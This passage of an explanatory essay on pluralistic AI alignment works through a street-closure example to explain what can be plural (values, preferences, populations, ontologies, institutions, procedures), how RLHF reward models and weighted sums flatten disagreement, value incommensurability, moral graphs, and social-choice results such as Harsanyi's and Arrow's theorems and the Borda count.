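# What AI alignment can be pluralistic about: values, preferences, populations, ontologies, institutions or procedures

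## What a claim to be pluralistic has to specify

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act as some person or group wants, or as some standard requires. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, Gabriel, a philosopher, divides this work into a technical challenge, getting a powerful system to follow human values at all, and a normative question, what it ought to follow. Pluralistic alignment is a branch of this research that starts from the observation that people answer the normative question differently. It has had its own workshops at machine-learning conferences since 2024. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), the source of much of the vocabulary in later papers, calls a system pluralistic if it can represent a diverse set of human values and perspectives.

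An AI system could be called pluralistic because it lists several opinions, because its answers track the results of a national survey, or because it follows rules written by members of the public. A city that buys a "pluralistic" assistant therefore learns very little from the label about what it is getting.

### One score for every answer

The worry about pluralism grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version used to train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors also ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000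 prompts. OpenAI used those rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, GPT-3 generated answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the purpose of the reward model as creating a scalar signal that training can then optimise. Reward models of the usual kind, which take their form from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, extract that signal as follows. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

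$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose that a hundred raters compare two answers about a shopping street, one in favour of closing it to cars and one against. Sixty prefer the answer in favour and forty the other. The best-fitting gap in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A hundred undecided raters, each of whom would pick closure on six occasions out of ten, would produce exactly the same gap. Training then pushes the model towards the higher score, and nothing in the 0.41 reveals whether the forty were careless or had shops on the street.

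Sorensen and colleagues object more generally that preference-based training assumes a model should fit the "average" preference, and so treats variation between people as noise.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's first pass over internet text. Lambert places it beside instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reply in question-and-answer form, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method that suits tasks where a program can check the result. No program can settle a contested question such as whether a street ought to close, so the training signal there still has to come from people's judgments or a stand-in for them, such as another model's ratings. The reward model is also not the only source of pressure towards one answer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes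 some of that pressure to companies' preference for products that scale and behave consistently, which leads them to smooth over disagreement unless an institution commits itself to something else. If this diagnosis of incentives is right, a better reward model will not be enough to preserve disagreement.

### Six things there can be more than one of

In the Mill Street example, a city's transport department asks an assistant whether to close the street to cars. How a developer should make the assistant pluralistic depends on the object of pluralism, which is the thing the system is meant to allow more than one of.

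A claim to be pluralistic might be about *values*, such as cleaner air, the shopkeepers' income, and easy access for people who cannot walk far. These can conflict even for one person. *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* describes a mayor who judges that a highway through a forest is, all things considered, best for her constituents, but who still rationally regrets the loss of the forest. A developer who wants this kind of pluralism would have the assistant explain what would be lost under each option for Mill Street.

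*Preferences* are people's rankings or ratings of the options. One resident puts full closure first, then weekends only, then no change, and her neighbour ranks them in reverse. The developer needs a rule for combining thousands of such rankings and must be able to defend it to the people who lose by it.

An assistant that is pluralistic about *populations* should match the distribution of answers in a reference population, the people whose answers define success. If 55 per cent of them favour closure, the assistant should favour it in about 55 of every 100 runs. The developer therefore needs survey data and has to decide whether to include commuters from the suburbs. Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional pluralism. They distinguish it from Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers, and steerable pluralism, in which it answers faithfully from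 a specified perspective.

An *ontology* is a system's working commitments about what exists, what can be measured and what counts as evidence. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, points out that a street can be infrastructure, memory, commerce, surveillance or refuge to different people. If the assistant represents Mill Street only through vehicle counts and photographs, its comparison will leave out most of these meanings, however many residents the city polls. Mushkani uses the term "ontological flattening" for cases where a contested meaning becomes a fixed category that is treated as neutral. To prevent this, the developer would have to let people challenge the categories themselves.

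*Institutions* are plural when separate organisations run separate systems. The city has its assistant, the traders' association has another, and a disability charity has a third that it trained on its own evidence. *Model Plurality* (Lu and Van Kleek, 2024) treats this ecosystem of models as a place to intervene, alongside data, architecture and fine-tuning. The developer's task here is mostly to make it possible for others to build, alter or switch systems, rather than to get the wording of any one answer right. The organisations around a model also shape what reaches it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) follows a user's wish for meaningful connection through a recommender system, where it becomes engagement metrics, then "daily active users" for the company and quarterly revenue for the market.

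The last object is the *procedure* by which people settle the system's rules. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), contrasts adding up individual views with arriving at principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement, which can give the result a legitimacy that adding up views does not. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) sketches how a city might set this up. A versioned public register would separate the qualities a benchmark can measure from those still in dispute, and a standing participatory body would update the register and could recommend a pause, a revision or a new commission. An assistant operating under such rules might still give a single, unqualified recommendation on Mill Street, which is not in itself a defect. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) observes that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, require people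 to converge, and it then matters whether they did so legitimately.

A system can be plural in one of these objects and uniform in another. Mushkani's example is a model that answers planning questions from several perspectives but always assumes that accessibility is something a camera can see. The reverse can also happen. Mushkani discusses a two-year project on images of public space that involved 30 community organisations. Participants proposed 634 concepts, reduced them in workshops to six criteria such as comfort and safety, and supplied 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. The researchers then used majority voting to turn these many-sided judgments into one preferred image per pair, so the training target recorded only winners even though participants had helped shape the categories. By the project's own figures, people preferred the trained model to its baseline, though neutral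 verdicts remained common, so reducing the judgments to winners had drawbacks but did not make the exercise worthless.

### Whose judgments, and who chose the judges

Suppose a vendor advertises that its assistant "reflects the views of Mill Street's residents". The object of this claim is a population, but the claim doesn't specify whose judgments define success or who had the authority to choose the aim and the population. The judgments might come from 1,200 people who filled in an online form, few of them over seventy. The vendor's product team might have decided that matching a population was the right aim, and that these 1,200 people were the population. The vendor could improve the survey without changing who makes those decisions, or it could hand the whole design to the city council, which might then pick a worse survey.

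Researchers often don't say whose judgments they are aligning a system to. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) found that many alignment papers refer to humans in general without specifying a group. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) initially assumed that influential papers on "value alignment" would at least engage with human values, but after a first pass it added a question about whether each paper defined them. Most of the 94 papers it reviewed did not, and used "preferences" as a stand-in. Ouyang and colleagues were more candid than most, writing that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that for a value to be part of a legitimate training target,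 anyone should be able to find out and verify which group shares it.

*Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the fullest account of how these decisions relate, dividing them into first-order and second-order value choices. First-order choices put a particular account of values into practice by defining and measuring them. Second-order choices concern who may legitimately make the first-order ones and by what process. An earlier version of the work, *Value pluralism and AI value alignment*, covers the first-order choices under the headings of criteria, origin, measurement and aggregation, and the second-order choices under legitimacy.

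| Heading | What someone has to decide | On Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | What counts as a value | Helpfulness to the department, or fairness between drivers and pedestrians |
| Origin | Which people supply the values | Residents, traders, or everyone who uses the street |
| Measurement | How to elicit and record them | Choices between pairs of answers, or written principles |
| Aggregation | How to combine them and resolve conflicts | Majority vote, or a veto for people who would lose access |
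| Legitimacy | What entitles anyone to settle the rest | A council vote, a contract, or nothing in particular |

In her talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), Kasirzadeh reported that the first-order choices in the projects she had reviewed looked a little random. She said developers had made them on unstated assumptions about legitimacy, with little justification for taking one route over another. This is one philosopher's reading of a young literature, and she gave no count, but it agrees with what the survey of 94 papers found about definitions.

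She warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial and insignificant plurality hides an approach that serves a single standard. An example would be an assistant that recommends closing Mill Street in five tones of voice, always with the same weighting of air quality against trade. She also holds that no implementation of value pluralism is the correct one, and that trying to make everybody converge on "pluralism" would contradict pluralist principles. If no version is right by default, a developer still has to defend the version it chose and cannot justify it just by calling it pluralistic.

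The framework has two weaknesses. The first is a regress. If the city council decides who may choose the criteria, someone can ask who gave the council that power. In a city, this questioning usually stops at a body whose authority people accept or at least know how to challenge. A company with users in a hundred countries has no such body. The second weakness is that the headings work best for values and preferences that someone collects from people and combines. They apply less well to earlier choices about representation, such as entering a street into the system as a traffic count before anyone has asked residents anything. Mushkani, who builds on Kasirzadeh's work, considers that earlier step underdeveloped in it. The aggregation heading can also be empty for institutions, where no one may be combining anything.

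### Accountability as four questions

A developer who has named the object, the judges and the source of authority may still not be accountable to anyone when the system fails. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) uses satire to show that a system can closely match a community's preferences without being answerable to the people it harms. Its imaginary company, ValueMulch, sells software that selects members of a community for conversion into food. The software serves 32 communities, and for the groups in the paper's results table, its selection rates are within four percentage points of what each community wants. A selected person has ten seconds to appeal through a mobile form. When survey respondents complain about the selections, the company deletes their complaints and replaces them with machine-generated responses. The satire is not evidence about any real product,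 and Hong and colleagues add in a note that they do not think all alignment work is evil.

Being accountable means owing someone reasons, evidence and a remedy for a stated kind of failure. For any object of pluralism, this raises four questions.

- To whom is the developer or operator accountable?
- For what failure?
- On what evidence could anyone tell that it had occurred?
- With what remedy?

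The answer to "to whom" need not be the people whose judgments trained the system. OpenAI's 40 contractors defined success for InstructGPT, but a wheelchair user who loses her parking space on Mill Street has no claim on them.

The answer to "for what" depends on which idea of pluralism is being used. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that conflicts of value should stay visible while people deliberate, and that no property of a model's overall spread of outputs can guarantee this. By that standard, an assistant could reproduce the city's 55–45 split perfectly across a hundred runs and still fail an official who asked once and saw only one side.

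A good test score can be weak evidence that a system is pluralistic. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models reach decisions on behalf of different organisations. In one domain, models had similar output accuracy even though they differed widely in how closely their decision process followed an organisation's policy. A city that checked only the final recommendations could not have told which organisation's values they reflected.

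On remedy, Mushkani distinguishes consultation, which lets people speak, from a right of appeal, which requires a named decision-maker to respond to their objections. With consultation alone, the wheelchair user can tell a workshop that the assistant's data on Mill Street omits her parking space, but the department can still close the street on Monday without responding to her objection.

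## Keeping several values in view

Even if the official who asks about Mill Street were the only person with an opinion on it, she could still be torn, because closing the street would improve air quality but might hurt trade and access. She could learn from a poll of residents how many people share each concern, but not how much clean air would make up for a lost shop.

Value pluralism is the philosophical view that there are several basic values that can't be reduced to one. Value monists hold that there is only one, such as well-being, and that other things matter because they contribute to it.

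### Real goods that conflict

Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford philosopher who popularised value pluralism, thought that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all real goods that can conflict. *The Specification Trap* (2025) summarises his 1969 essays as saying that these values are often incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for ranking them. Berlin thought this was a fact about the values themselves, so more knowledge or better reasoning would not change it. A judge who shows mercy to a sympathetic defendant may give up some justice, a loss that the mercy does not make up for.

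Berlin's pluralism differs from relativism, though the two can sound alike. Berlin thinks a society with no use for mercy is missing something good, while a relativist thinks mercy is good only relative to a culture or person that prizes it. Pluralists also reject ways of life that violate vital human needs. An assistant that treats every opinion as equally valid is therefore not following Berlin's view.

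Value pluralism can hold even when people agree. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) imagines that all ethics experts agree, with full certainty, on which values matter, and also agree that no single set of precise weights is correct. Some choices would still be hard despite this agreement.

Elizabeth Anderson and Joseph Raz give reasons to think that some goods can't be measured on a common scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, Anderson holds that to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and that people value different things in different ways. Someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship ordinarily thinks about what she owes her mother and her friend, rather than calculating which relationship is worth more. Anderson concludes that if comparing the overall worth of two goods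 would serve no practical purpose, there is no truth about how they compare. Ruth Chang replies that people do sometimes have to make such comparisons. Her reply has some force for a transport department, which can't dismiss comparing a bus lane with a row of shops as pointless.

Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because being someone's companion involves refusing to put a price on companionship. He does not claim that companionship is worth more than any sum. A person who takes the money has chosen a life without that sort of companionship, but has not reasoned badly. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. Even so, the example suggests that an assistant that quoted a price for the month apart would already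 have misunderstood what many of its users care about.

### The small-improvement argument

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". The most important confusion for a developer is between values and options. Two values can lack a common scale even when choosing between options that involve them is easy. In Wang's example, nobody hesitates between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, even though the goods are so different. A choice is hard, in Wang's sense, when neither option is better and they are not equally good.

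The main argument that such choices exist uses another of Raz's examples, a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang named it the small-improvement argument, and it goes like this:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse for her than the musical one.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
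4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical one. Step 3 denies this, so they are not equally good.

Neither career is therefore better than the other, nor are they equal. Raz regards such options as incomparable, but Chang thinks that many of them are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". She holds that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. Her argument uses a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. A small difference of a single kind should not make comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with each sculptor in the line,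 including Michelangelo. Critics have attacked this argument, which relies on a series of small steps, as the paradox of the heap does.

A monist can grant that the choice between careers feels hard but deny that this shows anything about value. Perhaps the person just doesn't know how each career would turn out. If she did, she might see that one is better, or that they are exactly equal and the extra salary should decide it. Wang answers with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang says the student would still find it hard to choose even if he could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. This doesn't quite refute the monist, because the student could know every outcome and still not know how much each one matters.

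The monist's other reply is that "better than" is vague. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not help. Similarly, it might be indeterminate whether law or music is better for her, without the two standing in some unusual relation. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Gustafsson (2013) agrees that the argument fails because some of its comparisons might be indeterminate. He also gives a counterexample to the main premise of the philosopher John Broome's argument that alleged incomparability is only indeterminacy. So neither argument settles whether options can be incomparable.

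Regret is even weaker evidence. The mayor who regrets losing the forest to her highway has already judged the highway best overall. James Griffin's explanation is that people can miss something irreplaceable even when they know they chose the better option, just as someone who clearly prefers vanilla might still miss the chocolate.

A developer doesn't need to wait for philosophers to settle why some choices are hard. If the cause is ignorance, a correct weighting exists but the developer doesn't know it. If the cause is vagueness or the lack of a common scale, no exact weighting exists. Either way, a developer who gives air quality a weight of 0.6 and trade 0.4 has made a decision and should be open about it.

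### Why a weighted sum never picks the middle reply

Suppose a shopkeeper asks the assistant whether her business will survive the closure of Mill Street, and the developer scores three possible replies from 0 to 10 for candour and for comfort. Reply A bluntly tells her the odds are bad and scores (9, 2). Reply B reassures her without mentioning the odds and scores (2, 9). Reply C outlines the odds with some encouragement and scores (5, 5).

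The simplest way to turn two scores into one reward is a weighted sum. If $w$ is the weight on candour, between 0 and 1, the totals are

$$A = 9w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 7w, \qquad B = 2w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 7w, \qquad C = 5.$$

| Weight on candour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 5 |

A beats C whenever $w$ is above 3/7, and B beats C whenever $w$ is below 4/7. Together those ranges cover every weight, so C always loses to at least one of them. The better of A and B never scores below 5.5. But A is less comforting than C and B is less candid, so neither beats C on both values.

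A developer who tries to get a balanced reply by adjusting the weights will therefore see the assistant switch from B to A at a weight of 0.5 and never choose C. Tuning can't fix this, because the problem comes from adding the scores. Across many conversations, tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of 5.5 on both values, which is better than C and is one possible defence of the sum. But the shopkeeper has only one conversation, and in it she gets either the blunt reply or the soothing one.

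A single reward can still favour C if it combines the two scores non-linearly. If the reward is the lower score, A and B each get 2 and C gets 5. If it is the product of the scores, A and B each get 18 and C gets 25. Both rules penalise a reply for doing very badly on one value, but they bring assumptions of their own. Taking the lower score only makes sense if a 5 for comfort means the same as a 5 for candour, and Berlin doubted that kind of common scale. An ordinary reward model could also favour C, because raters for a system like InstructGPT compare whole answers. If they like C best, the model can learn to score it highest.

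Any single score, linear or not, has another limit. If A and B have different scores, one reply counts as better. If their scores are equal, adding a little comfort to A either raises its score, so that it beats B, or leaves its score unchanged, so that the improvement isn't counted. A single score therefore can't count the improvement to A and still leave A and B unranked, which is the situation the small-improvement argument describes. Wang makes the general point that a global reward function presupposes that every pair of options can be ranked.

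*The Specification Trap* concludes from Berlin's premise that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. The premise alone doesn't establish this, because options may still be rankable when the values at stake lack a common scale. The conclusion holds if some choices are hard in Wang's sense. Even then, a utility function can encode one defensible way of choosing, as long as nobody presents it as the only one.

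### Separate scores, partial orders and written principles

One alternative is to keep several reward scores separate. The developer can then discard any option if another scores higher on one value and no lower on the rest. This is called Pareto optimisation, and in the shopkeeper's case it keeps all three replies. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies across seven schemes for distributing organs. They recorded each policy's total deaths, differences in access between regions, how far organs travelled, and how transplants were spread across levels of severity. They could rule out the policies that did worse on every measure, and they left the choice among the rest to the policy community. This is a good model for the Mill Street assistant when it has an official to report to.

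People can't use separate scores to tell which choices are hard. Preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake would both pass the test if "enjoyment of cake" were one of the scores. Two options that a person is indifferent between would also pass.

A partial order goes further by ranking some pairs of options and leaving others unranked. Wang suggests building one from several reward models with slightly different weights, each representing one permissible way to balance the objectives. The system prefers an option if all the models pick it, and treats the choice as hard if their picks differ. For example, a model that gives candour a weight of 0.4 picks B, and one that gives it 0.6 picks A. Raising A's candour score to 9.1 changes neither choice, so the proposal passes the small-improvement test. But each model is still a weighted sum, so none will ever pick C. The developer would have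 to include some non-linear models, and would also have to defend the range of weights that count as permissible. Wang presents the scheme as an untested concept and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

Training the models on people's choices would not reveal the right range. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday might prefer Lisbon, might have picked it arbitrarily, or might have talked herself into preferring it. Wang points out that her choice looks the same in each case. A language model's probabilities are ambiguous in the same way. If it gives two options equal probability, they might be equally good or hard to choose between, or the model might lack information.

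Many developers instead write their principles in ordinary language and train a model to follow them, an approach called constitutional AI. The text can include both candour and comfort without assigning numbers to them. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that text alone gives no reliable way to reason from the principles to a case. In its example, a student asks a model instructed to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could reasonably decide that helping means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. If a developer adds "but be safe" after an accident, the two instructions may interact in ways nobody predicted. Wang adds that this kind of training still settles the trade-offs through a single reward, but at an earlier stage.

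The objection is strongest against short lists of slogans. A longer document could explain why each principle matters and which takes priority in which circumstances. *Full-Stack Alignment* itself exempts law from the criticism because legal systems have precedents and procedures for interpretation. So the problem seems to be text that lacks these, and adding them might improve written principles.

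### Thick models of value and the moral graph

As an alternative, *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes a "thick model of value", a structured representation that constrains what can count as a value but leaves open which values anyone should hold. The paper compares this to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without determining what they say. A preference ordering is thin by comparison, because it records that someone put her career before her relationships but not whether she did so from ambition or under pressure from her family.

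The paper asks three things of a thick model. It should separate values from passing wants and addictions, handle shared norms as well as private aims, and carry over to situations that nobody foresaw. A developer could build one in several ways:

- by restricting what a value may be about, for example to criteria that people regard as part of living well;
- by requiring a link to real practices, such as a community's acceptance of a norm;
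- by testing whether a supposed value holds up across many standpoints, as honesty tends to;
- by admitting a new value only if it improves on an old one, as "respect for the person you are talking to" might explain when honesty should come before tact and when it shouldn't.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman ran an early experiment of this kind. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked each of them what a chatbot should consider when it answers one of three contentious questions. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

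A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed each participant. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices the person had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. It then wrote up the answers as a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, leaving out any that were only means to an end. The interviews produced a card for 97 per cent of participants.

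GPT-4 next wrote stories about people who moved from acting on one value to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values in each situation, they used PageRank, an algorithm first built to rank web pages, which ranks a value higher when the values it improves on also rank high.

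The median participant finished in 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt that the process had represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the graph was fair. For the fairness question, participants saw their own value beside two neighbours in the graph, so their answers are better evidence about where one value was placed than about the whole graph. The researchers also looked at 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion. The value these people expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants took part, but fell slightly on a simple count of votes. This is some evidence that values informed by relevant experience can rank highly without anyone naming experts in advance, though it comes from one value on one question.

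The graph is pluralist in that it keeps many values and ties each to the situations it suits, which a single score can't do. But the method assumes that most conflicts end in a wiser value that both sides can accept, and Berlin thought that some do not. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman left unresolved conflicts, about 4 per cent of cases, out of the graph. That figure doesn't measure how many moral conflicts are impossible to resolve, because GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change of value would seem a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could have influenced people's answers. They also accept that some questions are about who wins and who loses, that these may have no balancing value, and that the method might work differently in countries with very different cultures.

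The study left training a model on the graph for later work, so its fairness figures describe the graph, not how any assistant behaved. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models as a whole as "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing implementations". For now, a city could use values cards to prepare a consultation on Mill Street, but if it bought an assistant because of them, it would have to trust the vendor's claims about how the assistant behaves.

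### Acting without a common scale

A sceptic could say that keeping several values in view doesn't matter, because a system still has to act. The assistant must send the shopkeeper one reply, and any reply trades candour against comfort.

Acting does involve a trade-off, as the sceptic says, but the trade-off need not come from a fixed exchange rate. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. The second, weaker standard can justify sending either A or B even if nothing ranks them. Chang would call either choice rational only if some positive relation held between the options. If they are on a par, she thinks, a person can commit herself to one and so create a reason to stick with it. Wang doubts that current AI agents can resolve a hard choice this way rather than pick arbitrarily,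 and considers it unclear whether people should want them to.

The modest standard has a known weakness. A person could swap the legal career for the musical one, then the musical one for a slightly worse legal career, and end up worse off even though each choice looked justified. A rule against accepting anything worse than an option already turned down would prevent this. But the rule requires a memory of earlier choices, which an assistant that starts afresh in each conversation doesn't have, so the city would have to keep a record of them itself.

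How quickly a decision must be made also matters. Wang concedes that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice to its driver, so its makers have to fix the weights in advance. Engineers usually tune those weights on test scenarios, and according to Wang nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgment. It seems the makers should still explain the trade-offs beforehand, when there is time. At Mill Street, the department can wait a week, so it has time to explain a trade-off when it arises.

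Boot (2017) asks how anyone can rationally justify a choice between options when each is better on a different value and the values are incommensurable. Showing that the chosen option has the higher total can't justify it, but the department can reasonably demand that the assistant show the trade-off and give reasons for it. The failure to look for is a hidden loss, such as a recommendation to close the street that never mentions the disabled parking spaces. The assistant's explanation is weak evidence of how it weighed the values because, as Wang notes, it is hard to tell whether a language model's internal processes weigh anything at all. Officials would do better to ask for the options it rejected, how each fared on each value, and the weights or principles that someone chose in advance. They could then check whether a modest change in those weights or principles would reverse the advice.

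If it would, the department should say so when it announces the decision. It might write that it closed Mill Street to make the air cleaner, that it expects some shops to lose trade and some disabled visitors to lose parking, and explain why it judged the cleaner air to be worth those losses. The wheelchair user could then dispute those reasons and ask the department to reconsider.

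## Combining many people's preferences

Even if the department gives careful reasons for closing Mill Street, many residents may weigh air quality against trade differently. The department could instead let the residents decide. They would judge the assistant's answers, and the developer would train it on their preferences. The developer would then need a rule for combining their judgments. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every objective for training on preferences implicitly contains such a rule, so a developer can adopt one without choosing it.

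### One score for people who disagree

The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of $g$ between an answer's score and its rival's predicts that the answer will win a share $P = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ of the vote. A gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73 per cent of raters will pick the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 predicts 95 per cent. To fit the scores, the developer minimises

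$$-\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

over all the recorded comparisons. This penalises the model most when it confidently predicts the wrong choice.

With two answers, the scores can reproduce any split vote exactly. With three, the raters produce three percentages, one for each pair, but the model can adjust only two gaps between scores, because the third is the sum of the other two. Unless the votes happen to fit that pattern, some of the predictions will be wrong. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the best-fitting scores still correctly predict each answer's average share of votes across the answers it could be compared with. They trace this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. The scores contain no record of which people voted together.

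The next stage of training can magnify a small gap between two answers' scores. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the gap in scores and $k$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. With $k$ set to 10 and the gap of 0.41 from the 60–40 vote for closing the street, an assistant that initially recommended each option equally often would end up recommending closure about 98 times in 100.

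### Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum

The best theoretical argument for adding people's preferences together is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences over lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of closing the street and a 50 per cent chance of no change. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Among other things, she can rank any two lotteries, and her rankings are transitive.
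2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

Suzuki, in *A Measurement-Theoretic Modification of Harvey's Aggregation Theorem*, writes the conclusion as a formula. For any lottery $p$,

$$U(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i U_i(p) + c, \qquad \alpha_i > 0$$

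where $U_i$ is person $i$'s expected utility, $U$ is the group's, $\alpha_i$ is the weight on person $i$, and $c$ is a constant. The reason is that expected utility is linear in the probabilities, for each person and for the group. By the third premise, the group's utility can't change unless somebody's does. A linear quantity that depends only on other linear quantities has to be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

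*The Sign Estimator* (2025) adds the premise that the group's preferences treat people symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. It uses the theorem to motivate learning a reward that adds up users' utilities. Anyone who rejects the sum has to reject a premise, and it is hard to argue for overruling something that everyone prefers. The result is also fairly robust. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if the third premise fails only by a small, bounded amount, the group's utility stays within half that amount of a weighted sum.

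Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report Amartya Sen's criticism that the theorem has little relevance to social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what the philosopher John Broome calls "the standard objection", that the utility numbers might have no connection to well-being. The numbers represent how people choose between lotteries. One shopkeeper might refuse a gamble that could close her shop because closure could ruin her, and another might refuse because he hates gambling, yet their numbers could look the same. The first premise also excludes anyone who can't rank two options because the values at stake are incommensurable.

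A developer faces a more immediate problem. Harsanyi's sum needs everybody's utilities, while the raters have supplied only choices between pairs of answers.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

Another economist, Kenneth Arrow, studied what a group can do with rankings alone. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, summarise the conditions he set for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

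- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, whenever one particular person prefers A to B, the group does too, whatever anyone else thinks. Choosing a single winner instead of a full ranking doesn't help much, because a similar theorem covers that case.

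Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, cite Arrow-style impossibilities as an obstacle to setting alignment targets democratically, and say they have argued elsewhere that fair alignment of a single system to many stakeholders is impossible. Arrow's theorem alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it leaves open any rule that uses the strength of people's preferences, as Harsanyi's sum does, or that gives up one of Arrow's conditions. Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson to be that independence must be given up, so that the group's ranking of A and B may depend partly on what people think of C, as it already does in ordinary reward models.

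### The Borda count inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and draws the pairs uniformly at random, and that the model can give each answer any score.

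Suppose 100 raters compare three answers about Mill Street. X recommends closing it to cars, Y recommends closing it only at weekends, and Z recommends no change. Fifty-five raters rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the other 45 rank them Y, Z, X.

| Answer | Pairwise votes | Borda points | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (close) | Beats Y 55–45 and Z 55–45 | 110 | 0 |
| Y (weekends only) | Beats Z 100–0 | 145 | 0.53 |
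| Z (no change) | Loses both | 45 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers X to each of the other answers, but Y has the most Borda points and the highest fitted score. (Only the gaps between scores matter, so X is set at 0.) The fitted model predicts that 63 raters in 100 would choose Y over X, but only 45 do. The prediction is wrong because the same scores also have to fit the unanimous vote for Y over Z.

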